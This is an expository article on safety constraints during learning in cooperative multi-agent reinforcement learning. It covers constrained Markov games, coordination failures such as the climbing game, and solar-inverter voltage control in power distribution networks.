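# Safety constraints during learning in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning for physical control

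## Learning agents, shared goals and physical systems

Reinforcement learning builds a controller by trial and error. Engineers give the controller a numerical score for what happens, and an algorithm adjusts its rule for acting until the score rises, so engineers don't write the rule themselves. The method had its best-known successes in games, where losing a match does no harm. Researchers now also apply it to power networks, road traffic and teams of robots, where several controllers act on one physical system and a bad trial can break something. Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) deals with several learning controllers in the same environment. It is cooperative when all of them train to raise one shared score. Safety constraints are limits on what the controllers may do to the system, and they are hardest to meet while the controllers are still learning.

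### From one agent to several

Take a device that regulates the voltage at one point of a power network by switching equipment on and off. The device with its learning algorithm is the agent. The state is everything about the network that matters for what happens next, such as loads, voltages and switch positions. At each time step the agent takes an action, the network moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number that might be high when little energy goes to waste. A policy, written $\pi$, is the rule (usually a neural network) that turns what the agent observes into an action, or into probabilities over actions. Training aims to raise the expected return, which adds up the rewards of a whole run:

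$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $r$ is the reward, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over the runs the policy could produce. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

At first the agent does not know which actions lead to high returns, so it has to explore by trying actions whose results are unknown. In many methods the policy spreads some probability over many actions, and the algorithm shifts probability towards those that led to higher returns. The agent can only discover what switching the equipment off at noon does by trying it, and doing so can harm the network.

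With several agents, each one usually sees only part of the system. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, sets out the standard model, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. At every step all agents choose at the same time, each from its own observations. Their choices together form the joint action, the environment responds to that joint action, and the whole team receives a single reward. Because one observation rarely reveals the full state, an agent generally does better if its policy takes in the history $h_i$ of what it has seen and done. The joint policy is then

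$$\pi(\mathbf{a}\mid\mathbf{h})=\prod_{i}\pi_i(a_i\mid h_i)$$

In a product policy, each agent randomises independently of the others. If two cars reach a junction together and each enters with probability one half, both enter one time in four. Agents that learn at the same time also keep changing the conditions under which the others learn, which makes coordination difficult even without a safety limit.

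The usual remedy is centralised training with decentralised execution. The survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) calls this the dominant coordination model in current research. During training, the algorithm may use information from every agent. A common design has a central critic, a second neural network that estimates how good a joint situation is to help improve each agent's policy. After training, engineers discard the critic, and each agent acts on its own observations.

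The arrangement requires a training phase with central information. Amato's earlier text, *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), notes that researchers typically assume a simulator for this phase. Amato points out that without a simulator or another central training phase, the agents have to learn during live operation without prior coordination.

### Physical systems and local controllers

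A cyber-physical system is a physical process that computers sense and control. Control is safety-critical when a wrong command can injure people, destroy equipment or cut off a service that others depend on. In a power system, voltage has to stay between a minimum and a maximum, and leaving that range can damage equipment or, at worst, black out a large area (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*). In traffic, a vehicle has to keep a minimum distance from the others. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) describes three warehouse robots that carry one large payload past an obstacle. One robot must push sideways while the other two push forward, because the payload hits the obstacle if all three push forward.

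One central computer could in principle control every device, but this becomes difficult at scale because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten devices with five settings each already have nearly ten million combinations at every step. According to Amato, central control during operation also assumes that communication is fast, free and perfect, which is hard to achieve across a power network or motorway that spans many kilometres. Sensing is also local. A car's sensors cover only nearby cars, and often no authority could collect all the readings in time.

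When each agent acts on its own partial view, finding the best joint policy belongs to a much harder class of problems than finding the best policy for one controller that sees everything. In the worst case, the computation needed for the fully observed problem grows polynomially with its size, while Amato describes the growth for the decentralised problem as "essentially doubly exponential". Practical methods therefore aim for good policies instead of optimal ones. Local control also affects safety more directly, because many safety limits concern the joint state. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a minimum distance between any two drones in a swarm, which no single drone can check from its own observations.

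### The constrained Markov game

The standard model adds costs and limits to the setup described so far. A cost is a number, separate from the reward, that records harm or the breach of a physical limit. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) formulates safe cooperative learning as a constrained Markov game. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the joint action. "Game" comes from game theory, although the agents here do not compete. The table lists the parts of the model, using the payload robots as an example.

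| Part | Symbol | Three robots with one payload |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | $i=1,\dots,n$ | The three robots |
| States | $s\in\mathcal{S}$ | Positions and speeds of robots, payload and obstacle |
| Observations | $o_i$ | What robot $i$ senses |
| Joint actions | $\mathbf{a}=(a_1,\dots,a_n)$ | The direction and force of each push |
| Transitions | $P(s'\mid s,\mathbf{a})$ | How the payload moves in response |
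| Shared reward | $r(s,\mathbf{a})$ | Progress towards the delivery point |
| Costs | $c_j(s,\mathbf{a})\ge 0$ | For instance, 1 for each step in contact with the obstacle |
| Limits | $d_j$ | The amount of cost $j$ that the team may incur |

The agents' task is to find the joint policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{c_j}(\pi)\le d_j\ \text{ for every } j$$

where $J_{c_j}$ is the same kind of sum as the return, with cost $j$ in the place of the reward. A policy that meets all the limits is feasible. One could instead subtract the costs from the reward with fixed weights and drop the limits altogether, but then the designer has to guess the weights, and a wrong guess yields a policy that earns a high score and breaks the limit. The constrained form keeps the two apart.

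Versions of the model differ in how they define costs and what information policies can use. Gu and colleagues give each agent its own costs, which depend on the state and that agent's own action. An agent's action affects other agents' costs only through the next state. For example, a car that runs a red light may not endanger other cars immediately, but it can cause a hazardous tangle a moment later. Their formal definition also lets every policy depend on the full state $s$, although a local controller normally observes only part of it. Zheng and colleagues use one cost and one limit for the whole team, with policies that depend on local observations. This is closer to a shared physical system, but it doesn't specify which robot should change its behaviour when the payload hits something.

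### Limits on average and limits at every step

The limit in the formula above is an expected-cost constraint. It bounds the cost that a policy accumulates on average over many runs. An every-step constraint has to hold at each moment of each run. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the two as

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d\qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr\nolimits_{\pi}\big[c(s_t,a_t)\le d\big]=1\ \text{ for every } t$$

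(in slightly different letters). The $d$ on the left limits the total over a whole run, while the $d$ on the right limits the value at a single step.

Suppose an expected-cost constraint allows a voltage controller to spend an average of five steps per run outside the permitted band. One policy spends five steps outside the band in every run. Another stays inside for 99 runs and spends 500 steps outside in the hundredth. Both satisfy the constraint, though an engineer would hardly regard them as equally safe. Both would violate an every-step constraint that forbids leaving the band.

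Discounting further loosens a limit on the average. With $\gamma=0.99$, a breach at step 500 counts for less than a hundredth of the same breach at the start. Zheng and colleagues therefore don't discount their cost, so the worst breach of a run counts in full whenever it occurs.

A strict limit on expected cost also limits the probability of any breach. If each step in an unsafe state has a cost of 1, the probability that a run contains a breach is no larger than the expected number of unsafe steps. An undiscounted limit of 0.01 therefore means that at most one run in a hundred contains a breach, and a limit of zero rules out breaches altogether. However, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022) warn in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a bound of zero may ruin the reward.

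Most physical limits must hold at every step, since a single excess of torque can wreck a robot's joint. Researchers often replace them with limits on averages, which are easier to optimise. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) cites work that relaxes bounds on voltage, battery charge and power quality into one discounted sum. Some equipment tolerates a brief violation, but for equipment that does not, a policy can satisfy the relaxed constraint and still cause damage.

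To satisfy a constraint at every step, a controller also has to check whether its current state will lead to a violation later. A car can be at a legal distance from the car ahead but closing so fast that no braking will prevent a collision. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes the safe set, the states where every limit holds now, from the feasible set, the states from which the limits will keep holding under the current policy. The car in this example is in the safe set but outside the feasible set.

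### Three claims under one name

García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, gave the field its usual definition, which asks a system to respect safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". The "and/or" covers a great deal. Papers that report safe learning may be making any of three claims:

- **Constrained objective:** the algorithm takes a safety constraint into account when it updates the policy.
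- **Safety during learning:** the agents breach no limit while they are still exploring.
- **Safety of the finished policy:** the policy breaches no limit once training is over.

None of these implies the others. *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared algorithms on a task with obstacles. One was a primal-dual method, which penalizes the constrained quantity and increases the penalty weight while the policy exceeds the limit. Although the constraint was part of its objective throughout, this method produced significant violations during training, whether the weight started at 0 or at 4. Two other algorithms satisfied the same constraint during training.

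Taking care during training does not guarantee that the finished policy will behave safely. *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026), a paper on robots, notes that training-time methods give guarantees about the distribution of outcomes but do not ensure that the constraint holds in each state the robot later meets. Conversely, agents that crash a million times during training may end up with a policy that never crashes. Those crashes are harmless in a simulator but would not be on a real motorway, so a claim of safety during learning means little unless the reader knows where the learning took place.

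Papers also mix the question of when a breach happens with the separate question of what kind of limit it breaks. Gu and colleagues prove that, under the conditions of their theorem, every intermediate joint policy satisfies the constraints. This guarantee applies during learning, but it limits only expected cost, so single runs may still go over the limit. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies the stricter problem in which constraints must hold with probability one, even during training.

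*CSPO* (2026) reports how often its algorithm violates the constraint, but counts violations only after the first 30 per cent of the training budget. This is a reasonable way to study how training settles down, but it leaves out the period when the policy has had the least training. On a real system, violations during that period would matter as much as later ones.

Kushwaha and colleagues judge that safety during learning is much harder to ensure than safety of the final policy, and note that guaranteeing it typically requires extra assumptions, such as well-behaved dynamics or a safe initial policy. Researchers disagree about which assumptions are worth making, and their views fall into four groups. The first is to let the agents learn under a limit on expected cost, so that the algorithm itself balances reward against harm. The second is to add a shield that checks each joint action the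 agents propose and replaces unsafe ones before they take effect. The third, which is more cautious, is to explore only in a simulator and run only a fixed policy, with guards around it, on the real system. The fourth is to allow learning on the real system, provided that the agents start with a policy known to be safe and move away from it only as far as the evidence allows.

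## Why agents that learn together fail to coordinate

All four approaches face a problem that exists even without a safety limit. Agents that share one reward have no conflict of interest, yet they often learn to coordinate poorly. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012) studied the causes in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*. Independent learners are agents that each run an ordinary single-agent algorithm and cannot observe what the others do. They are popular because they need little memory. With seven agents and six actions per agent, storing values only for each agent's own actions takes 42 values per state, while a table of all joint actions takes 279,936.

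### An environment that keeps changing

An independent learner treats the other agents as part of its environment. Suppose for simplicity that all policies depend on the state $s$. The probability that agent $i$'s action leads to the next state $s'$ is then

$$P_i(s'\mid s,a_i)=\sum_{\mathbf{a}_{-i}}P(s'\mid s,a_i,\mathbf{a}_{-i})\prod_{j\neq i}\pi_j(a_j\mid s)$$

where $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ stands for the actions of all the other agents. The physics, $P$, stays the same throughout training. The other agents' policies $\pi_j$ do not, so $P_i$ changes whenever they learn something. This is non-stationarity. A voltage regulator may learn that raising its setting helps, because its neighbour does nothing. Once the neighbour has learned to raise its own setting too, the same action pushes the voltage too high, and the first regulator's experience is out of date.

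Convergence proofs for single-agent learning assume that the probabilities of each action's outcomes stay fixed. Claus and Boutilier (1998) point out in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* that an agent's estimates may never converge unless the other agents' policies eventually stop changing.

Exploration makes coordination harder. If each of $n$ agents independently explores with probability $\varepsilon$ at a given step, the probability that at least one explores is $1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$. At $\varepsilon=0.05$, this is 40 per cent for ten agents and 92 per cent for fifty. After a bad result, an agent can't tell whether the cause was its own action, a partner's exploration, a lasting change in a partner's policy or random noise in the system. If it adapts too quickly to a partner's exploration, it may give up a good policy, and Matignon and colleagues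 describe how the other agents then adapt to that change.

### One reward for the whole team

A single reward shared by the team also doesn't show which agent's action produced it. The review *Cooperation in MAL* (2023) describes this as the credit-assignment problem. If nine regulators improve the voltage and a tenth makes it slightly worse, the reward still rises, and the algorithm makes all ten actions more likely. The larger the team, the less each agent's reward depends on its own action.

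One remedy is to compare what happened with what would have happened if one agent had acted differently. COMA, a method by Foerster and colleagues, does this with a central critic $Q(s,\mathbf{a})$, which estimates the return that follows a joint action. The score for agent $i$ is

$$A_i(s,\mathbf{a})=Q(s,\mathbf{a})-\sum_{a_i'}\pi_i(a_i'\mid h_i)\,Q\big(s,(\mathbf{a}_{-i},a_i')\big)$$

The sum is the average value over agent $i$'s possible actions, with the other agents' actions held fixed. For the tenth regulator, the score is negative even though the team did well. But the critic has to estimate the value of joint actions that the team may rarely have tried, and any errors in those estimates carry over into the score.

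### Different observations and competing plans

Local observations limit what a team can achieve, however well it learns. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero et al., 2024) illustrates this with a guessing game. Two agents each see a random bit and choose a bit. The team earns 10 if both choices match the bit that the *other* agent saw, −10 if neither does, and 0 otherwise. A central controller that saw both bits would earn 10 every time. Separate agents average 0 whatever their policies, because neither has any information about the bit it needs to match.

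Agents with full information can still fail to coordinate if there are several good plans. In a simple game from Claus and Boutilier, two agents each pick one of two actions, and the team earns 10 if the picks match and nothing otherwise. The two matches are equally good, so neither agent has a reason to favour one. Repeated play usually solves this easy case. In 100 trials, the agents soon settled on a match, and each match came up about half the time.

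Coordination gets harder when agents are penalized for mixing two plans. In the penalty game, each agent has three actions. The agents earn 10 if both choose the first action or both choose the third. If one chooses the first and the other the third, they receive a penalty, say −100. They earn 2 if both choose the middle action, and 0 for every other combination. With a partner that explores uniformly, the first and third actions each average −30 and the middle one averages 0.7, so Claus and Boutilier expected agents to end up almost always on the plan worth 2.

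Matignon and colleagues got a better result at the same penalty: their independent learners reached one of the best plans in 97 per cent of 500 trials. They had first tuned the schedule for reducing exploration, largely by trial and error, and they report that changing one setting could turn a success into a failure. Such tuning is hard to rely on when every failed run has consequences.

### The climbing game

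The best-known example of failed coordination is the climbing game of Claus and Boutilier. Each agent acts once, and both receive the same reward, which depends on their pair of actions.

| | Column agent: A | Column agent: B | Column agent: C | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row agent: A** | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.3 |
| **Row agent: B** | −30 | 7 | 6 | −5.7 |
| **Row agent: C** | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.7 |
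| **Column average** | −6.3 | −7.7 | 3.7 | |

The best joint action is (A, A), worth 11. But at the start, each agent's partner chooses at random, so the agent's estimates approach the averages in the margins. C has the highest average for both agents, so both gradually move to (C, C), worth 5.

Their next moves depend on the algorithm. Claus and Boutilier used Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a running estimate of each action's value and mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. While the agents were still exploring, the row agent found that B earns 6 against a partner that plays C, and switched to B. The column agent then found that B earns 7, and switched as well. They stayed at (B, B), which is a Nash equilibrium because neither agent can gain by changing its action alone. An agent that tries A by itself gets −30. Lyu and colleagues trained agents that adjusted action probabilities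 directly. These agents did worse and settled at (C, C), probably because by then they hardly ever tried anything else.

This failure is called relative overgeneralisation. Agents prefer an action that does tolerably well with any partner over one that does very well with the right partner. *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out the threshold in a simpler game, where two agents earn 3 if both choose A and −6 if only one does. A becomes the better choice only when the partner plays it at least two-fifths of the time, but an agent exploring three actions uniformly plays it one-third of the time. In the climbing game, if the partner divides its remaining probability equally between B and C, it has to play A about 61 per cent of the time before A is the row agent's best action, and about 65 per cent for the column agent, so neither agent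 has a reason to play A that often until the other does.

Physical controllers often set a continuous value, such as a force or voltage, instead of choosing from a short list. *Multiagent Soft Q-Learning* (2018) shows analytically that methods that adjust policies in small steps suffer from relative overgeneralisation in continuous games too.

Claus and Boutilier prove that if every Q-learning agent keeps sampling all its actions while its exploration gradually fades, the agents will almost surely converge to an equilibrium. The team may still never find (A, A), because (B, B) is also an equilibrium. Claus and Boutilier add that convergence can take very long in complicated games, since fading exploration slows every later change of plan.

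Agents can reach the reward of 11 if they learn optimistically. An optimistic learner remembers the best reward each action has ever brought and ignores worse ones, assuming that a partner's exploration caused them. In the climbing game, the row agent's best rewards are 11 for A, 7 for B and 5 for C, so it picks A, and the column agent picks A for the same reason. In tests by Matignon and colleagues, plain independent Q-learning reached 11 in 16 per cent of trials, and the optimistic version reached it in all of them.

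That success depends on noise-free rewards. When Matignon and colleagues made the reward for (B, B) random, with an average of 7, the optimistic version found the best joint action in only 7 per cent of trials, because it mistakes a lucky draw for the true value. A more cautious version, which learns slowly from bad results instead of ignoring them, succeeded in 82 per cent of trials in that game but in none when all the rewards were random. The optimistic version also has a drawback on physical systems, because the agents still incur every penalty that it ignores.

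### A critic with information from every agent

Claus and Boutilier tested agents that could learn the whole table, because they observed each other's actions and kept a value for every joint action. These agents did only slightly better than independent learners. Each agent still had to choose its own action, so it averaged the joint values over what it expected its partner to do, which gave almost the same averages as before.

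The same difficulty affects the central critic, the most common remedy today. Its best-known form is multi-agent proximal policy optimisation (MAPPO), which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2021. A round of training works as follows:

1. The agents act with their current policies, and the algorithm records what happens.
2. A central critic $V$ learns to predict the return from information about the whole system.
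3. The algorithm computes the advantage of each step, $r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$, which is positive when things went better than the critic predicted.
4. Each agent makes its action more likely if the advantage was positive and less likely if it was negative. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move far from the old policy in one round.

Lyu and colleagues analysed what such a critic can contribute. They assumed that the critics are accurate and compared one central critic, supplied with every agent's history, with a separate critic for each agent. The average update to each agent's policy turns out to be exactly the same. A separate critic learns the average over the partners' behaviour directly, while a central critic learns the joint values and the policy update averages over them afterwards:

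$$Q_i(h_i,a_i)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})\;\big|\;h_i,a_i\,\big]$$

In the climbing game under uniform play, the row agent's action A therefore scores an average of −6.3 with either design. Lyu and colleagues ran each design 50 times, and both settled on a payoff of 5, while a central controller that chose both actions reached 11. The central critic had learned that (A, A) is worth 11, but the separate policies could not use that information.

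They also proved that updates from a central critic vary at least as much as those from separate critics. A separate critic gives the row agent's action C a steady 1.7, while a central critic gives it 0 or 5, depending on what the partner did. The theory assumes accurate critics from the start, so it leaves out a practical advantage of central critics, which are often easier to train accurately.

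Another problem arises when the critic receives the true state instead of the agents' histories, as is common. If an agent has to spend time looking for an obstacle, a critic that receives the obstacle's location as input may assign no value to the search. Lyu and colleagues prove that conditioning the critic on the state alone can bias the updates, and they recommend a critic that receives both the state and the histories.

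The choice of critic made little difference on most of the popular benchmarks tested. This may be partly because agents can observe most of the environment in many of them. A good benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a method will work in a power network, where each controller sees only its own part.

Researchers have since combined central critics with optimism. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) added an optimistic update to MAPPO. Agents trained with the update reached the best joint action in the climbing game, while those trained without it stopped at a worse one. Both versions had a central critic, so the improvement came from how the policies treat bad results.

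### Splitting a joint value among the agents

QMIX, by Rashid and colleagues (2018), takes another route. Each agent has a network that gives a value $Q_i(h_i,a_i)$ to each of its own actions. During training a further network mixes these into one joint value, and the algorithm fits that joint value to the team's returns. After training the mixing network is no longer needed, and each agent simply picks its own highest-valued action. For this to work, the separate choices have to add up to the best joint choice. QMIX ensures this with a monotonicity condition:

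$$\frac{\partial Q_{\text{tot}}}{\partial Q_i}\ge 0\quad\text{for every agent } i$$

If raising one agent's value $Q_i$ never lowers the joint value $Q_{\text{tot}}$, agents that each maximise their own $Q_i$ also maximise $Q_{\text{tot}}$. Ten devices with five settings each then need 50 comparisons instead of one for each of the $5^{10}$ joint actions. Fitting $Q_{\text{tot}}$ also assigns credit, because it adjusts each agent's network according to its effect on the joint value.

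The condition guarantees only that the agents' choices agree with the *fitted* joint value, which may be wrong. A monotone function must rank one agent's actions in the same order whatever the others do. In the climbing game, the order depends on the other agent's action. If the column agent plays A, the row agent gets a higher reward from A than from C (11 versus 0), but if the column agent plays B, the row agent gets a lower reward from A than from C (−30 versus 0). No monotone function can reproduce this table.

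An older and simpler method, value decomposition, models the joint value as a sum of individual values. If the agents try all nine joint actions equally often, the best-fitting sum assigns −9.2 to (A, A), whose true value is 11, and 8.8 to (C, C), whose true value is 5. Both agents then choose C. QMIX can represent more functions than a sum, but to rank A first for both agents it would still have to overrate the two joint actions worth −30. On evenly sampled data, underrating the single joint action worth 11 produces a smaller error.

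*Analysing Factorizations of Action-Value Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tested several ways of splitting joint-action values in a many-agent version of the game. The split values ranked the suboptimal actions correctly, but the value of a single joint action could be completely wrong if that reduced the total error. A network that learned a separate value for every joint action did not learn the table in the available time because there were too many entries. Splitting is therefore often the only practical choice for a large team, but its errors fall on the joint actions where the agents' choices depend on each other most.

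### Updating one agent after another

MAPPO updates all agents at once, so updates that would each improve the reward on their own can lower it when combined. Suppose the voltage is 2 units too low, and each of two regulators can either hold its setting or raise the voltage by 3 units. The reward is minus the distance from the target. If both hold, the reward is −2. If only one raises the voltage, it ends up 1 unit too high and the reward is −1, so either regulator would improve the reward by 1 by raising the voltage while the other holds. If both raise it, the voltage ends up 4 units too high and the reward falls to −4.

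Heterogeneous-agent trust region policy optimisation (HATRPO), by Kuba and colleagues (2021), avoids this by updating the agents in sequence. Its basis is the multi-agent advantage decomposition, which Gu and colleagues also use for their constrained algorithms. Let $Q_\pi^{1:j}(s,a_1,\dots,a_j)$ be the expected return if agents 1 to $j$ take the given actions now and the remaining agents follow their current policies. The advantage of agent $j$'s action, given what the agents before it have chosen, is

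$$A_\pi^{j}(s,\mathbf{a}_{1:j-1},a_j)=Q_\pi^{1:j}(s,\mathbf{a}_{1:j})-Q_\pi^{1:j-1}(s,\mathbf{a}_{1:j-1})$$

Adding these up for all the agents makes every intermediate term cancel, which leaves the advantage of the whole joint action:

$$A_\pi(s,\mathbf{a})=\sum_{j=1}^{n}A_\pi^{j}(s,\mathbf{a}_{1:j-1},a_j)$$

The identity holds for any joint value, including tables that QMIX cannot represent. In the voltage example, regulator 1 gains 1 by raising its setting. Given that change, if regulator 2 also raised its setting, the joint value would fall by 3, from −1 to −4. The two terms sum to $1-3=-2$, which matches the true loss when both raise. Holding changes nothing, so regulator 2 holds and the team keeps the gain of 1. Each agent looks for an improvement given the changes already made and can always keep its old policy, so none of the terms has to be negative and a later agent's update need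 not cancel an earlier one.

Real updates shift probabilities by small amounts instead of switching actions outright. They also change which states the system visits, which the decomposition does not account for. HATRPO therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the old policy. Agent $j$ chooses the new policy $\hat\pi_j$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[A_\pi^{j}(s,\mathbf{a}_{1:j-1},a_j)\big]-\nu\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}^{\max}(\pi_j,\hat\pi_j),\qquad \nu=\frac{4\gamma\max|A_\pi|}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

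The average is over states visited under the old joint policy, with the earlier agents already using their new policies. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}^{\max}$ measures the difference between agent $j$'s old and new action probabilities in the state where they differ most. In theory, this penalty guarantees that the expected return never falls from one round to the next.

The guarantee assumes exact advantages and a very large penalty. At $\gamma=0.99$, $\nu$ is 39,600 times the largest advantage, which permits only tiny steps. Finding the largest difference over all states can also be intractable, as Gu and colleagues note, so working versions rely on approximations that the theorem does not cover. Sequential updates prevent agents from undoing each other's progress, but the return may still stop rising too early if the first agent to move would lower it. At (B, B) in the climbing game, the first agent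 to update would lose by moving towards A while its partner still plays B, so it stays, and so does the next.

### Two cars at a junction

Gu and colleagues argue that joint actions can be hazardous even when every individual action is safe. In their example, two cars, each unaware of the other, both decide to cross an unprotected junction and crash, although either could have crossed safely if the other had waited.

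The cars have two good plans, one for each order of crossing, and they can fail by each following a different plan. Let the first car enter with probability $p$ and the second with probability $q$. Under a product policy, where the cars choose independently, both enter with probability $pq$, which is zero only if $p$ or $q$ is zero. Without a common signal, they can therefore rule out a crash only if one car always gives way. A traffic light lets them take turns because it gives both cars the same information.

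Learning can lead to a crash in a similar way. If both cars currently wait, each finds that entering would save time and harm nobody, and if both update at once, both start to enter. If they update in sequence, the second car's update accounts for the first car now entering, so the second keeps waiting. Exploration can still cause crashes. If the first car always enters and the second has learned to wait but still tries entering one time in twenty, they will crash in one of every twenty meetings. The second car learns to avoid this from the low reward, which it receives only after a crash.

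## What trial and error can do to a physical system

The usual argument for safety constraints during learning starts from the fact that a crash outside a simulator does real damage:

1. To learn, agents have to try actions whose effects they do not know.
2. Some of these actions cause harm that nobody can undo.
3. A penalty in the reward teaches agents to avoid a harmful action only after the harm has happened.
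4. Therefore, something other than the reward must limit what the agents try.

The conclusion also assumes that the agents explore on the real system, a premise missing from the list. In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) describe training in a simulator as typical for physical systems, but add that engineers may have to continue training on the physical system afterwards because simulators differ from reality. The argument applies to that later training and to any agent that learns on the real system from the start.

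### How far the premises hold

Agents need information about an action's effects to learn its value, but they can get that information without trying the action themselves. Power engineers have equations that predict the voltages in a network from the power flowing in and out at each point. Akter and Nazaripouya (2026), in *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation*, use such equations during training to predict the voltages before each action takes effect. If any voltage would leave the permitted range, a module that imitates a human operator corrects the action. They tested this with one agent on a simulated 13-node network.

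This only works if the equations match the network. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control on Power Distribution Networks*, note that the electrical properties of real distribution lines can be quite uncertain, and they list not needing an exact model as an advantage of MARL. Learning is therefore most attractive where engineers are least able to predict what an untried action will do.

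Whether harm can be undone depends on the system. In an example from Imrie and colleagues, a small delivery vehicle can spend up to about 20 time steps in hazardous zones before its cargo is at substantial risk, but a single collision ends the mission, and recovering a damaged vehicle endangers the people who fetch it. An agent can learn by entering a hazardous zone a few times, but to learn about collisions by trial and error, it has to collide with something.

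A penalty can teach an agent before harm occurs if it grows as the system approaches danger. If a voltage of 1.04 is penalized more than one of 1.02, an agent can learn which direction is dangerous before it passes a limit of 1.05. This requires a measurable quantity that changes gradually as the system nears harm. It also gives little protection at the start of training, when a policy's actions are close to random and one step can take the system from safe to unsafe. Akter and Nazaripouya note that a very large penalty also makes the agent overly cautious and restricts its exploration.

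With these corrections, the argument still supports restricting actions before they take effect, or starting from a policy that is already safe. It gives less support to methods that use an adjustable penalty, because the penalty increases only while the agents are breaching the safety limit.

### Why more agents make it worse

If each of $n$ agents explores independently with probability $\varepsilon$ at a given step, the probability that at least one of them explores is $1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which grows with the size of the team. With 20 agents that each explore 5 per cent of the time, it is 64 per cent. With 67 agents that each explore 1 per cent of the time, it is 49 per cent, so the whole team follows its learned policies at only about half of the steps.

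Engineers can reduce each agent's exploration rate as the team grows, but this slows learning. To keep the chance that at least one of 20 agents explores at a given step to 5 per cent, each agent may explore only about 0.26 per cent of the time. It then needs roughly twenty times as many steps to collect the same number of trials as an agent that explores 5 per cent of the time.

The formula counts explorations, most of which may be harmless. It also assumes that agents explore only occasionally. Controllers that set a continuous value often explore by adding random noise to every action, so all of them deviate at every step. But independent deviations partly cancel. If $n$ devices affect a voltage equally, the typical swing grows with $\sqrt{n}$, so four times as many devices double it.

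Delayed effects make harm harder to trace. A battery that discharges in the afternoon may have nothing left for the evening peak. Mylonas, Varvarigos and Tsaousoglou (2025), in *Safe Bottom-Up Flexibility Provision from Distributed Energy Resources*, therefore penalize agents whose batteries are less than half full at the end of a run. If 20 agents each explore on 1 per cent of steps and the harm appears ten steps after its cause, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one agent has explored in that time, which leaves the agents with several possible causes.

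### Solar inverters and voltage limits

Voltage control in distribution networks, which carry electricity locally to homes and businesses, is one of the most developed test cases. Solar panels connect to these networks through inverters, which convert direct current into alternating current. An inverter can also shift the voltage by supplying or absorbing reactive power, the part of the power flow that moves back and forth without doing useful work. In the MARL version of the problem, each inverter is an agent that chooses how much reactive power to supply or absorb.

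Engineers measure voltage relative to its nominal value, which they write as 1.0 per unit. The usual permitted range is 0.95 to 1.05. Heavy demand in the evening can pull the voltage below the range, and strong sunshine at midday can push it above. For a single connection point, or bus, at the end of a line, Wang and colleagues give the approximation

$$v_0-v\approx\frac{r\,(p^{L}-p^{PV})+x\,(q^{L}-q^{PV})}{v}$$

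where $v_0$ is the voltage at the start of the line and $v$ the voltage at the bus. The line has resistance $r$ and reactance $x$. Consumers at the bus draw active power $p^L$ and reactive power $q^L$, and the inverters supply $p^{PV}$ and $q^{PV}$.

For example, suppose a bus has two inverters, with $v_0=1$, $r=x=0.1$, $p^L=0.2$, $p^{PV}=1$ and $q^L=0$. If the inverters neither absorb nor supply reactive power, the voltage at the bus is about 1.07, which is too high. If each absorbs 0.4 units of reactive power, the voltage is about 1.00. If one inverter then explores by absorbing nothing, the voltage rises to 1.04 and stays within the limit. If both do this in the same step, it rises to 1.07, a danger that neither agent could have discovered by exploring alone.

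With two agents that each explore 5 per cent of the time, both explore in one step out of 400. With 20 agents, at least two explore together in 26 per cent of steps. The effect of one bus on another weakens with distance, as Wang and colleagues note, so not every pair is dangerous. But the voltage at each bus depends to some degree on the power at all the others, so no agent can work out the effect of its action from its own setting alone.

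Equipment does not fail as soon as the voltage leaves the operating range of 0.95 to 1.05, but protective devices disconnect it if the voltage strays too far or for too long. One disconnection can lead to others. If a solar inverter disconnects when the voltage is low, the network loses the power it was supplying, the voltage at neighbouring buses falls further, and more inverters may disconnect. High voltage can spread similarly if the disconnected equipment was absorbing reactive power.

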